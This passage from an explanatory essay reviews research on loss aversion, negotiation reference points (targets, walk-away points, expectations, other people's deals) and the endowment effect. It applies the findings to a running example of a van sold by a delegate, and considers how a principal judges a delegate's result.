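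The prediction changes if the trial is riskier and would bring either $35,000 or $5,000. Either driver might then end up ahead or behind, and the 1992 formula predicts that both will settle, because a possible large loss outweighs an equally likely large gain. Gain and loss frames should therefore matter most in disputes where every likely result falls on the same side of the reference point. When the range of results is wider, loss aversion makes a settlement attractive even to people who regard it as a loss.

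Claimants often have a lawyer, who acts as their delegate. In *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement*, Guthrie and Korobkin present experimental data suggesting that lawyers follow rational choice theory more closely than other people do when choosing between a settlement and a trial. They suggest that this may help explain why most lawsuits settle despite the psychological obstacles. If they are right, a lawyer and a client can disagree about the same offer because only the client sees it as a loss. The lawyer may then persuade the client by explaining the odds or by describing the offer as a gain, so a delegate who is less affected by a frame can still use it to influence the principal.

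### Satisfaction with equal and unequal splits

The experiments on bargaining and settlement mostly recorded choices. Fewer studies measured satisfaction, which is closer to the judgment a principal makes after reading a report. In *Effects of gain-loss frames on satisfaction with self-other outcome-differences* (de Dreu, Lualhati and McCusker, 1994), 110 undergraduates read a scenario and rated a series of paired outcomes, one for themselves and one for another party. The scenarios varied the gain or loss frame for each party and whether the relationship was cooperative.

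When the relationship was not cooperative, participants with a gain frame were as pleased with an equal result as with one that favoured them. Participants with a loss frame paid comparatively little attention to the difference between the two outcomes or to the kind of relationship. People thinking about a loss seem to care mainly about its size and less about how the other party did.

De Dreu (1996), in *Gain-Loss-Frame in Outcome-Interdependence*, tested whether people with a gain frame wanted equal shares or shares in proportion to what each side had contributed. The 94 participants responded to a scenario in which they had contributed more than, less than or the same as a co-worker. Their own outcomes were better than expected in the gain frame and worse than expected in the loss frame. Those with a gain frame cared more about both equality and proportion. A principal faces a similar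 loss frame when a delegate predicts $9,500 and then sells for $9,000.

A more recent study surveyed people who had just taken part in a simulated negotiation. It covered satisfaction with the economic outcome and with oneself, as well as the other party's satisfaction and willingness to negotiate again. Across these measures, negotiators with a gain frame responded more to equal results and to results in their own favour, while those with a loss frame responded more to results that favoured the other side. Negotiators with a loss frame were also more sensitive to changes in the two parties' combined earnings.

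This partly contradicts the 1994 finding that people with a loss frame are insensitive to differences. The undergraduates in 1994 rated outcomes on paper, while the later participants had sat across from the person who did better than them, which may have made a disadvantage harder to ignore. The later study also made it possible to examine being ahead and being behind separately. If people with a loss frame resent being behind but take little pleasure in being ahead, they could appear insensitive in an analysis that combines the two.

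For the van, the buyer's limit determines who did better. If the buyer would have paid at most $10,000, the $9,000 price was halfway between that limit and the owner's $8,000 walk-away point, so each side got $1,000. If the buyer would have paid up to $11,000, the owner still got $1,000 but the buyer got $2,000. The simulated negotiation results suggest that learning of the $11,000 limit would bother the owner more if she already saw the sale as a loss, and that learning of an equal split would raise her satisfaction more if she saw the sale as a gain. How much a gain frame raises satisfaction may therefore depend on what else the report mentions.

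### How much more losses weigh

Researchers express loss aversion as a coefficient, λ (lambda), the weight of a loss divided by the weight of a gain of the same size. The simplified scoring for the van sets λ at 2. The largest review, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The average was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs changed the average much.

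Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with those of two smaller reviews, which both give lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt's review of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices put λ at 1.49 in a basic model and 1.73 in a more elaborate one. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries with both gains and losses. The table applies each figure to the van, again without curvature.

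| Source of λ | λ | Score against market price | Score against target | Score against price once paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula | 2.25 | +550 | −1,250 | −5,750 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | +609 | −955 | −4,865 |
| Brand choices, elaborate model | 1.73 | +654 | −730 | −4,190 |
| Brand choices, basic model | 1.49 | +702 | −490 | −3,470 |
| Lotteries | 1.31 | +738 | −310 | −2,930 |
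| Losses weigh the same as gains | 1 | +800 | 0 | −2,000 |

The scores against the opening offer and the walk-away point stay at 2,500 and 2,000, because the price is a gain over both. Against the target, the sale scores below zero for every published estimate in the table. If gains and losses had equal weight, an owner judging the sale against the target would be indifferent, but most of the gap between the scores against the target and the opening offer would remain.

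Some psychologists think it may be better to assume that losses and gains generally carry equal weight. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that the evidence does not show that losses have more impact than gains on the whole, and that scientists have kept believing that they do despite contrary findings. They would prefer research on when losses matter more and when gains do. Even Rozin and Royzman, who were convinced that loss aversion is generally real, admitted in 2001 that simple losses and gains of money do not reliably produce it. Harinck and colleagues found in 2007 that gains seemed to have more impact than losses when the sums were small.

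Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* that this conclusion was overstated, but that the call for more attention to context was worthwhile. According to an outline of the reply (beoutlines, 2019), they accepted that loss aversion is less firmly established and less universal than most people assume. Their main objection was that Gal and Rucker had played down people's refusal of bets with very favourable odds, which is some of the best evidence for loss aversion. On the simplified scoring, someone who refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 must have a λ above 1.5.

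Refused bets are strong evidence that people are cautious, but the пain of losing may not be the reason. A person may prefer to leave things as they are, out of habit or because the bet looks like a trick. The van's owner isn't deciding whether to take a bet when she reads that the sale fell $1,000 short of her target. To learn how much the shortfall matters to her, a researcher would have to ask how she feels about it and compare her answer with how she would have felt about $1,000 above the target.

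Another reply in the same exchange agreed that loss aversion has weaker support than most researchers think, but defended a broader claim from prospect theory, that people are more sensitive to changes in value near a reference point, whether or not losses count for more than gains. Research on goals, comparison with other people and thoughts of what might have been fits this claim without requiring loss aversion. If the claim is right, an extra $100 would matter more to the owner when the price is close to her target than when it is far away. The simplified scoring leaves this out because it counts every dollar on the same side of the reference point equally.

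λ also varies much more between individual principals than the narrow interval from Brown and colleagues might suggest, because that interval is for the mean across studies. In laboratory samples, roughly a quarter of participants appear to be *gain-seeking*, meaning they give gains more weight than losses. The share seems to be higher outside the college-aged groups that laboratories usually recruit. If the van's owner is gain-seeking, with a λ of 0.8, the sale scores +200 against her target. She would then approve of it against every reference point except the $12,000 she once paid.

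## Targets, walk-away points and other people's deals

Negotiators who focus on their target tend to get better prices but be less satisfied with them. In the last experiment of *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*, Galinsky and colleagues reminded participants of their BATNA after the negotiation but before asking how satisfied they were. Those who had focused on their target became more satisfied.

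The price was already settled when people got the reminder, so the reminder can only have changed how they judged the price. If someone reminded the van's owner of the other buyer's $8,000 and she stopped thinking about her target, her score for the same sale would rise from −1,000 to 2,000.

In a negotiation textbook that Mann and colleagues cite, Leigh Thompson turns the finding into advice that negotiators should think about their goal during the negotiation and about their best alternative afterwards. A principal could follow both parts of this advice by giving her delegate the target and keeping the best alternative in mind herself.

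Part of the dissatisfaction may come from a negotiator's own opening offer. Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, explain that people who focus on their target open more ambitiously, which raises the final price. But the opening offer also becomes a reference point, and every concession from it can look like a loss. If the delegate had first asked $11,500 for the van, the owner might see $9,000 as a $2,500 loss, though the high opening offer may have got her that price. Since ambitious targets and ambitious opening offers tend to go together, it is hard to tell which one causes the dissatisfaction.

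### Ratings of a fixed price

Thompson (1995), in *The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success*, gave every seller in a scenario the same price, so that differences in satisfaction could not come from differences in price. In her first experiment, 206 psychology students imagined selling a sailboat for $175,000 and rated how successful they felt on a seven-point scale. They all had an aspiration of $250,000, but the least they would accept was $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. Average ratings fell from 5.22 to 4.30 to 3.41 as this minimum rose. The students also imagined selling a house for $225,000, with a minimum of $150,000 and an aspiration of $250,000, $300,000 or $350,000. Ratings fell from 6.02 to 4.88 to 4.41 as the aspiration rose.

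Some of these differences may be reasonable. The scenario defined the aspiration as the most the seller could conceivably get in the current market, so a student given the $350,000 figure had reason to think the house had sold cheaply, while a student given the $250,000 figure had sold near the top of the market. A boat owner who would have accepted $50,000 gained more from the sale than one who needed $150,000. To isolate the effect of a comparison, an experiment has to give everyone the same figures and change only which figure they think about.

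### One offer with three ratings

Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019), in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, did this in four experiments, with 1,522 participants after exclusions. In the first, MBA students played the seller of a three-bedroom condominium. Their target was $520,000 and their walk-away point was $380,000, the best offer from another buyer. The researchers told one group that successful negotiators recommend focusing on the target, and asked them to write briefly about what it meant for the negotiation. A second group did the same for the walk-away point, and a third received no prompt. Everyone then learned that a buyer had offered $450,000, halfway between the two figures.

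Sellers who had focused on their walk-away point rated their satisfaction with the offer at 4.74 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for sellers given no prompt and 3.30 for those who had focused on their target. Their counteroffers were also about $25,000 lower on average than those of the target group. So the walk-away point acted as an anchor that pulled counteroffers toward it (assimilation) and as a reference point that made the offer look better by comparison (contrast).

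In the other experiments, the prompt came in a message from the buyer. The buyer stated the offer and then asked how it compared with the seller's minimum price or fallback offer, or with the seller's target or ideal price. Any message in the no-prompt groups contained only the offer.

| Experiment | Measure | Walk-away point | No prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condominium, MBA students | Satisfaction | 4.74 | 4.05 | 3.30 |
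| | Counteroffer | $510,092 | $521,283 | $534,880 |
| Condominium, online participants | Satisfaction | 5.37 | 4.91 | 4.16 |
| | Counteroffer | $470,200 | $506,778 | $522,717 |
| | Lowest acceptable price | $433,900 | $466,515 | $484,899 |
| Condominium, salespeople | Satisfaction | 5.02 | – | 4.31 |
| | Counteroffer | £483,155 | – | £497,914 |
| | Lowest acceptable price | £448,026 | – | £472,713 |
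| Restaurants, weak outside offer | Satisfaction | 5.45 | 5.05 | 4.46 |
| | Counteroffer | $8.58m | $9.04m | $9.05m |
| Restaurants, strong outside offer | Satisfaction | 1.54 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| | Counteroffer | $10.34m | $9.82m | $10.25m |

One sentence from the other side changed the ratings, even among professional salespeople. The sellers also gave the lowest price they would accept. The average was below the offer of 450,000 (in dollars or pounds) among sellers who got the question about their walk-away point, and above it in every other group. By those averages, the offer was good enough only for the sellers who got that question, although all the sellers had a much lower walk-away point. Some may have meant the lowest price they would accept at that stage, with more bargaining to come. Still, these answers are better evidence than a satisfaction rating that a reference point can affect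 whether someone takes a deal.

The question about the target left recipients less satisfied, which few people would expect. When Schaerer and colleagues asked three groups which of the two questions they would rather use in a negotiation, between 69 and 89 per cent chose the one about the target. Sixty per cent of the undergraduates explained their choice by concern for the relationship, such as not wanting to offend the other side.

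The fourth experiment varied the strength of the outside option. Participants played the retiring owner of a restaurant chain who had a target of $10.5 million and an offer of $7.5 million from a buyer. When a venture capital firm's rival offer was $4.5 million, asking sellers about their minimum price had its usual effect. When the rival offer was $9.5 million, sellers asked about their minimum were less satisfied than those asked nothing, and they demanded more. Their satisfaction did not differ reliably from that of sellers asked about their target.

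The simplified scoring doesn't fully predict this last result. An offer of $7.5 million is $2 million short of the walk-away point and $3 million short of the target, so thinking about the walk-away point should have hurt less than thinking about the target. Ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, which may have hidden a difference. Sellers may also treat an offer below their walk-away point as unacceptable, with little concern for the size of the gap. If the other buyer had offered the van's owner $9,500, a reminder of that offer would rightly have made her unhappy with a $9,000 sale.

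These participants all rated an opening offer that they could still try to improve, and they had nothing of their own at stake. A seller may be happy with $450,000 as a first offer and unhappy with it as a final price. The reminder experiment by Galinsky and colleagues is closer to a principal's position, because its participants were judging terms they had already agreed to.

### Expectations

The van's owner hoped for $10,000 but may not have expected to get it. A separate line of research compares outcomes with what people thought was likely.

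*Outcome Satisfaction in Negotiation* (Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry, 1994) applied this idea to bargaining. In its model, a negotiator's satisfaction depends on profit and on *expectancy disconfirmation*, the difference between the actual and the expected outcome. They found that this difference correlated with satisfaction and that negotiators with low expectations were happier with their agreements. The correlation leaves some doubt about the cause, since people who expect little may be easier to please in general.

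Köszegi and Rabin's model, which also uses recent expectations as the reference point, covers a principal who is unsure what to expect. She compares the outcome with each result she thought possible and gives more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose the van's owner thought $8,500 and $9,500 equally likely. A price of $9,000 is then a $500 gain compared with the first and a $500 loss compared with the second. If losses count double, the felt part of her score is half of 500 minus half of 1,000, or −250, and her total is 750. If she had been certain of $9,000, the felt part would have been zero and the total 1,000. In this model, uncertainty leaves her slightly disappointed even when the price matches her average expectation.

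The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how likely each result is. Negotiators often can't do this, and their expectations shift as offers come in. An owner who gets a message after every round may expect about $9,000 by the time the sale closes, whatever she expected at the start, while her target may still be $10,000. It therefore matters when researchers ask about expectations, because a prediction made before the bargaining may no longer be the expectation with which the negotiator compares the result.

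### What other buyers and sellers got

Novemsky and Schweitzer distinguished two kinds of social comparison. An *external comparison* is with someone in the same role in another deal, such as another van seller. An *internal comparison* is with the other party to one's own deal.

Their first experiment tested external comparisons after real bargaining. In class, 354 students negotiated in pairs over a used truck. Sellers had another buyer at $3,500, and buyers could get another truck for $5,500. Afterwards, the experimenter asked one pair to reveal its price. In some sessions this was a pair that had settled at $5,500, and in others a pair that had settled at $4,500. One session had no pair at $5,500, so the experimenter used a price of $5,250. The experimenter then handed out the satisfaction survey, pretending to have forgotten it earlier.

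Buyers were more satisfied if they had heard the high price from another pair, and sellers if they had heard the low one. Average satisfaction was 12.9 versus 11.8 for both roles, on the sum of two 11-point scales. The difference is small, but that single price still influenced students who had just spent up to 40 minutes talking to their counterpart.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The differences pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts effects in the predicted direction alone. The researchers also assigned prices to whole groups of about 20 pairs, and there can have been only about nine groups. The analysis treated the students as independent, so a difference in mood between groups could be mistaken for an effect of the price.

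Scenario studies gave clearer results. In one, 265 people at a train station read a scenario in which they bought an old coin for $80 and would have paid up to $110. Some versions mentioned a friend who had paid $100 or $60 for a similar coin. Some also gave the lowest price the seller would have taken, either $70 or $30. Readers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 9.

| What the buyer learns about the seller | Friend paid $100 | No friend's price | Friend paid $60 |
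|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.31 | 5.68 | 4.41 |
| Would have sold for $70 | 6.63 | 4.73 | 4.17 |
| Would have sold for $30 | 3.83 | 3.10 | 3.80 |

Readers liked having done better than a friend but not learning that they had done better than the seller. A buyer who would have paid $110 gains $30 by paying $80, while a seller who would have taken $70 gains $10. Readers who learned this gave an average rating of 4.73, compared with 5.68 for those who learned nothing about the seller or a friend. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.083), but the same effect was significant in an analysis of all the versions that controlled for how much readers thought the coin was worth.

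The drop may have happened because readers felt bad about taking the larger share, or because they regretted not saving the extra $10. A follow-up with 155 undergraduates tested these explanations against each other by varying the seller's gain.

Readers' average happiness was lowest, at 3.62, when buyer and seller each gained $30. It was 6.08 when the seller gained $10 and 6.87 when the seller gained nothing. If guilt were the cause, readers should have been happiest when the gains were equal. People seem to treat the other side's gain as money they failed to get. Negotiators also tend to assume that they have already won most of what was available, so hearing the truth is likely to disappoint them.

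The result complicates the earlier evidence that people with a gain frame like equal splits. If the van's owner learned that the buyer would have paid $10,000, she might find the equal split fair, or she might think about the extra $1,000 her delegate could have obtained. Learning that the buyer's limit was $9,300 could also bother her, even though she would have gained far more than the buyer.

An expert valuation weakens the influence of other people's prices but doesn't always remove it. Novemsky and Schweitzer asked 202 airport passengers about the same $80 coin, with an appraisal of $120, an appraisal of $45, or no appraisal. The table gives their average satisfaction.

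| Appraisal | Friend paid more | Friend paid less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.31 | 2.63 |
| $120 | 7.41 | 5.80 | 1.61 |
| $45 | 3.09 | 2.68 | 0.41 |

Only the last difference was too small to be reliable. Buyers can enjoy a good purchase less when a friend got a better deal, but learning that a friend did even worse does little to make them feel better about a bad one. If the same is true of sellers, the van's owner would still mind a neighbour getting a higher price, even if a dealer assured her that $9,000 was excellent.

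### Competing reference points

Novemsky and Schweitzer also compared several models of satisfaction in one group of negotiators. Another 188 business students predicted the price they would agree on, then bargained over the truck. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction, guessed how their result compared with those of others in the same role, and estimated the worst price their partner would have accepted. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in satisfaction each model explained. The percentages include a small penalty for extra terms, so a model that combines all the others can have a lower percentage than one of them.

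| Model of satisfaction | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Final price | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Final price and the partner's estimated gain | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Final price and its difference from the predicted price | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Guessed standing among others in the same role | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| All of these together | 21.1% | 18.5% |

Students' guesses about other people's results best explained their satisfaction in both roles, and the price itself explained very little. But the students made these guesses in the same questionnaire in which they rated their satisfaction, so the satisfaction may have produced the guess. Someone who is pleased with a deal may assume that she must have beaten the others. The predicted price does not have this problem, because students wrote it down before bargaining. The comparison therefore somewhat favored the guess over the predicted price, and the small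 effect of hearing a real price in the first experiment also suggests that it overstates the guess's importance. Even the combined model leaves about four fifths of the variation in satisfaction unexplained.

Thompson compared the effects of targets and walk-away points in a second experiment, with 203 students. All of them imagined selling a property for $40,000, halfway between their walk-away point and their target. Average success ratings were 4.58 for students with a range of $10,000 to $70,000, 4.80 for $20,000 to $60,000 and 5.10 for $30,000 to $50,000. Only the first and last groups differed reliably. The group that felt least successful had beaten its walk-away point by $30,000, compared with $10,000 for the group that felt most successful.

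Thompson concluded that aspirations matter more than minimum goals, but loss aversion would produce the same pattern even if students gave both equal attention. If losses count double, the widest range gives a felt gain of 30,000 and a felt loss of 60,000, a total of −30,000. The narrowest gives a felt gain of 10,000 and a felt loss of 20,000, a total of −10,000. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but both imply that a price midway between the van owner's target and her walk-away point will probably feel to her more like a failure than a success.

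The separate comparisons that Ordóñez and colleagues found also show this asymmetry. Their participants judged how an MBA graduate would feel about a salary offer after learning what one or two similar graduates would earn. For each comparison salary, earning less than the other graduate lowered satisfaction more than earning more by the same amount raised it. But participants thought an offer much less fair if others got more, and also somewhat less fair if others got less. An owner whose van sells for more than her neighbour's could therefore be more satisfied with the sale than if the prices were equal, and still consider it less fair.

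But a simple sum of separate comparisons does not fit the coin ratings. If each comparison had a fixed weight, the friend's price should change the ratings by the same amount whatever readers knew about the seller. It changed them by 2.90 points when readers knew nothing about the seller, and by almost nothing when they knew the seller would have taken $30. One very bad comparison seems to leave the others little influence. The lowest ratings were above 3 on a scale that starts at 1, so they still had room to fall.

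It is also unclear whether people without a prompt pick one reference point or blend several. In the three comparisons where the offer beat the walk-away point, the average satisfaction of Schaerer and colleagues' no-prompt groups was close to halfway between those of the two prompted groups. That could reflect blending, or a mixture in which half the people thought about the target and half about the walk-away point. A mixture should have produced a standard deviation of about 1.5 in the two condominium experiments. The actual figures were about 1.1 and 1.3, which looks more like blending. In the restaurant experiment, the predicted and actual figures were both about 1.3, which fits a mixture. Kahneman and Grant's students mostly seemed to pick a single standard, so people may do either, depending on the task.

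A reference point's prominence also seems to matter. In *The Influence of the Tri-reference Points on Fairness and Satisfaction Perception*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2018) gave participants a salary offer, told them what a peer would earn, and varied the participants' minimum requirement, status quo and goal. These three points changed how participants reacted to the peer's salary when the researchers set them explicitly, but not when the points were only implied. A target the owner wrote in her instructions may therefore affect her more than one she vaguely had in mind.

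A missed deal can replace the usual price as the reference point. *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia* examines why people who have missed a very good deal often pass up a later one that is merely good. Participants listed their thoughts about the current offer, and the researchers averaged the comparison prices that participants mentioned. The average was about 97, close to the full price, when there was no missed deal, 88 when the missed deal was slightly better than the current offer, and 66 when it was much better. People in the last group tended to describe the current offer as a loss. Their comparison prices also varied much more widely, perhaps because some compared the offer with the missed price and others with the full price.

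A near miss may have a similar effect. Schaerer and colleagues cite a study in which Olympic bronze medallists were more satisfied than silver medallists, probably because those with silver had just missed gold and those with bronze had just made the podium.

Professional negotiators use several reference points. Of the 58 whom Mann and colleagues interviewed, 42 mentioned their own goals, 34 their limits and 33 a previous agreement with the same partner. Fewer mentioned deals made elsewhere (25), the best alternative agreement (16) or an earlier proposal (15). These counts cover whole negotiations, including preparation, so they do not show which comparison determined anyone's final opinion of a deal. In 38 per cent of the cases they described, the negotiators used different reference points afterwards than while bargaining.

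A mayor negotiated with a state ministry over compensation for taxes that a group of towns had lost in the pandemic. His limit was full compensation, but the towns got 93 per cent on average. When he needed their approval, he judged the result by the ministry's opening offer instead of his limit.

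## Ownership and the endowment effect

The owner paid $12,000 for her van and has driven it for years. Either fact could make $9,000 look low to her. Owning the van may change what it is worth to her, whatever she paid. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of ownership in laboratories, using goods that people got for free, and the effect of purchase price in the housing market.

The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The economist Richard Thaler named it in 1980. Economists call the two amounts *willingness to accept* and *willingness to pay*. Standard theory predicts that they should be almost equal for a cheap good such as a mug, because owning one barely changes a person's wealth.

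### Mugs, tokens and chocolate

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. Owners marked on a list the prices at which they would sell, the other students marked those at which they would buy, and the researchers calculated the price that balanced supply and demand. Since the seating decided who got a mug, the students who liked mugs most were as likely to start without one as with one, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the number of trades ranged from one to four. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75.

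The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenter would exchange for a stated sum of cash. They used the same forms and made 33 trades in three rounds, exactly as many as theory predicted. In another experiment, the researchers drew the price at random, so nobody could gain by bluffing. The median seller still wanted $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

The effect also appeared when people bargained face to face. In 35 pairs of students, one partner held a ticket worth $3 to them and $5 to the other, and 29 pairs agreed on a price. The students then bargained over a chocolate bar that one partner had won in a game. Only seven bars changed hands, when 17 or 18 should have if ownership did not affect how much the students valued them.

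Two more experiments added a group of *choosers*, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. The table gives the median value each group put on a mug.

| Group | Decision | 77 students | 117 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Keep their mug or take the money | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | Receive a mug or the money | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | Pay for a mug or keep their money | $2.87 | $2.00 |

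Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, since both would leave with either a mug or some cash. Yet sellers valued the mug at more than twice what choosers did in the smaller experiment, and exactly twice in the larger one.

### Rival explanations

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion. A chooser compares two gains, while a seller compares a gain of money with the loss of a mug. If losses count double, sellers should ask twice what choosers would accept, and they asked for close to that. If paying for a mug also feels like a loss, buyers should offer about half of the choosers' value. In the smaller experiment they offered 92 per cent of it, which suggests that parting with money hardly felt like a loss. In the larger one they offered only 57 per cent, so the evidence on buyers is less consistent.

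Loss aversion of this size cannot explain every gap between buying and selling prices. Ackert, Church and Dwyer (2005), in *When the Shoe Is on the Other Foot*, mention a review in which Horowitz and McConnell found that willingness to accept was about seven times willingness to pay. That literature includes goods such as clean air and hunting licences. People may demand enormous sums for a public good because they object to selling it at all, which is less likely with a mug or a van.

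A different explanation is that people like things more because they own them. Sellers in the usual experiment are also owners, so the experiment cannot separate their dislike of losing a mug from their fondness for a mug they own. Morewedge, Shu and colleagues (2009), in *Bad riddance or good rubbish?*, separated the two by asking people who already owned a mug what they would pay for an identical second one. These buyers were not giving up a mug, but they offered as much as sellers demanded.

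Shu's *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* reports prices from what appears to be the same experiment, with 90 students. Buyers without a mug offered $2.47 on average, sellers asked $4.26, and owners offered $4.52 for a second mug. The appeal of a matching pair does not explain the owners' higher offers, because students who had no mug and priced two together offered only $2.22 for each. Owners and sellers also rated the mug as more likeable than buyers did. Loss aversion does not easily explain this, because rating a mug does not involve giving it up.

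Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that the gap reflects preferences at all. When the price is random, a seller does best to state the lowest sum she would accept. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to her but she writes $5 out of a habit of haggling. If the price turns out to be $4, she keeps the mug when she would have been better off with the cash. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler tested whether such misunderstandings could explain the reported gaps. They trained participants, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared.

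Kahneman and colleagues' token markets only partly answer this objection. Students who misread the forms should have traded tokens badly too, but a token has its value printed on it, while the owner of a mug has to decide what it is worth, and old bargaining habits have more room to influence that decision. Ackert and colleagues also note that Plott and Zeiler's procedure may have led participants to think the experimenter wanted them to ignore ownership.

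Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in a reassessment with almost the same title. They too found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent one for lottery tickets, which also appeared in Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data. Plott and Zeiler replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010) that the lotteries were only practice rounds, that many of the answers in them were irrational, and that their claim was about mugs. They also conceded that two sentences of their original abstract should have been worded differently. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler failed to replicate the original result in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (2015). Training can evidently remove the gap in some laboratories, but nobody has shown that confusion produces it everywhere.

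Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick suggested in 2012 that sellers are mainly trying to avoid bad deals. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, endorses this account. An owner who values a mug at $3 may know that it sells for $6 in shops. Selling it for $4 would leave her better off but would feel like a bad deal. A buyer who also values the mug at $3 has no reason to pay $4, even though that is below the shop price. On this account, the seller's reference point is the market price, and ownership matters because it makes her a seller, and a high market price makes sellers hold out for more.

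Ericson and Fuster still regard loss aversion as the leading explanation in their review of this literature, *The Endowment Effect*. They think reference points based on expectations might reconcile the conflicting results. A student who expects to take a mug home would feel its loss more than one who expects to sell it. The explanations can also all be true at once. The van's owner could be fond of the van, overstate her minimum out of habit, and dislike selling below the market price.

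### Goods for use and goods for sale

Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold for resale, such as a shopkeeper's mugs, just as nobody feels a loss when exchanging a $5 note for $6. In *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion*, Novemsky and Kahneman (2005) proposed more broadly that people feel no loss aversion for goods they give up "as intended", which usually includes money spent on ordinary purchases. Their experiments gave the idea preliminary support.

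It is unclear how the principle applies to the van. A dealer who bought it last week to resell at a profit should feel no loss on giving it up. The owner bought it to drive but has since decided to sell it, so she too is giving it up as intended. Kahneman and colleagues expected endowment effects mainly for things that people bought to use and cannot easily replace, and she could buy a similar van for about $9,200. However, the length of time she has owned the van may strengthen the effect. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* describes a 1998 finding by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein that people value an object more the longer they have owned it, possibly because they grow used to having it.

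Even if she isn't attached to the van, she may mind getting less than the $12,000 she paid for it. The mug experiments provide no evidence on this, because the students had paid nothing for their mugs.

### Homes that have lost value

Homeowners usually remember what they paid, and public records often show it. In *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (2001), David Genesove and Christopher Mayer used purchase prices to study condominium sales in downtown Boston in the 1990s, after prices there had fallen. Sellers facing a loss on their purchase price asked $25 to $35 more than other sellers for every $100 of expected loss. They obtained only $3 to $18 more when they sold, and were much less likely to sell in any given period.

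On those figures, an owner who had paid $12,000 for a van now worth $9,200 would ask $700 to $980 above the market price, or $9,900 to $10,180. Her $10,000 target falls in that range, so it might come partly from the price she paid. If she found a buyer, she would get about $84 to $504 more than a seller without a loss. But the purchase price is probably a weaker reference point for a van than for a home, because owners know that vans lose value every year, while many people expect a home to hold its value.

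When condominium owners in Boston faced a loss, those who lived in their units raised their asking prices about twice as much as investors did. That fits Novemsky and Kahneman's distinction, since investors are closer to holding their property for exchange. Investors still responded to losses, so holding something as an investment does not make its owner indifferent to the purchase price.

A seller with a large mortgage may also hold out because she needs the money for her next deposit, rather than because she dislikes taking a loss. Genesove and Mayer allowed for the size of the mortgage, as did Andersen, Badarinza and colleagues in *Reference Dependence in the Housing Market* (2022), which uses Danish administrative records and a model of how households list and sell their homes. They estimate that losses relative to the purchase price affect households about 2.5 times as much as gains.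 Danish sellers raised their asking prices more steeply once they faced a loss, and an unusual number of sales closed at about the price the owner had originally paid. The quality of the homes can't easily explain this clustering, since a home's features don't make it worth exactly what its owner paid for it.

Most homes sell through estate agents, who have no purchase price to recover. Using an agent evidently does not remove the effect, perhaps because the owner sets the asking price and can refuse any offer. A delegate with authority to accept an offer could behave differently.

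### Whether a delegate feels the loss

Several experiments suggest that people acting for someone else are less affected by ownership. Marshall, Knetsch and Sinden (1986), in *Agents' Evaluations and the Disparity in Measures of Economic Loss*, asked students to choose between a dollar and a lottery ticket. Some imagined owning the ticket and could sell it for a dollar, while others could buy it for a dollar. Fewer students chose to buy the ticket than to keep it. When students chose for a friend, the difference was no longer significant. Two more tests showed the same pattern, and a test with real money was consistent with the hypothetical ones.

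A non-significant gap is weaker evidence than a measured gap of zero, but Ackert and colleagues report that the advisers' decisions also differed significantly from those of people choosing for themselves. They add that the advisers only accepted or rejected a fixed price. The tests therefore do not measure how much lower an adviser would have set an owner's minimum.

Business agents may think about what an asset would sell for. Arlen, Spitzer and Talley (2002), in *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships*, put participants in an agency relationship like those found in many firms and found no significant endowment effect. A further test suggested that participants acting as agents valued entitlements mainly for exchange rather than for use.

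In Shu's second experiment, 78 students set a price for a future participant who would be either a buyer or a seller. Half of the students had just received a mug.

| Person setting the price | For a future buyer | For a future seller |
|---|---|---|
| Owns an identical mug | $4.77 | $4.44 |
| Has no mug | $3.42 | $3.70 |

The price depended on whether the student setting it had a mug, and hardly at all on whether the other person would be gaining or giving one up. With so few students, the experiment could have missed an effect of selling of up to about 80 cents, though that is well below the $1.79 gap between buyers and sellers in Shu's first experiment. An estate agent who lives in the same building as the client might therefore value the client's flat more highly than an agent from across town.

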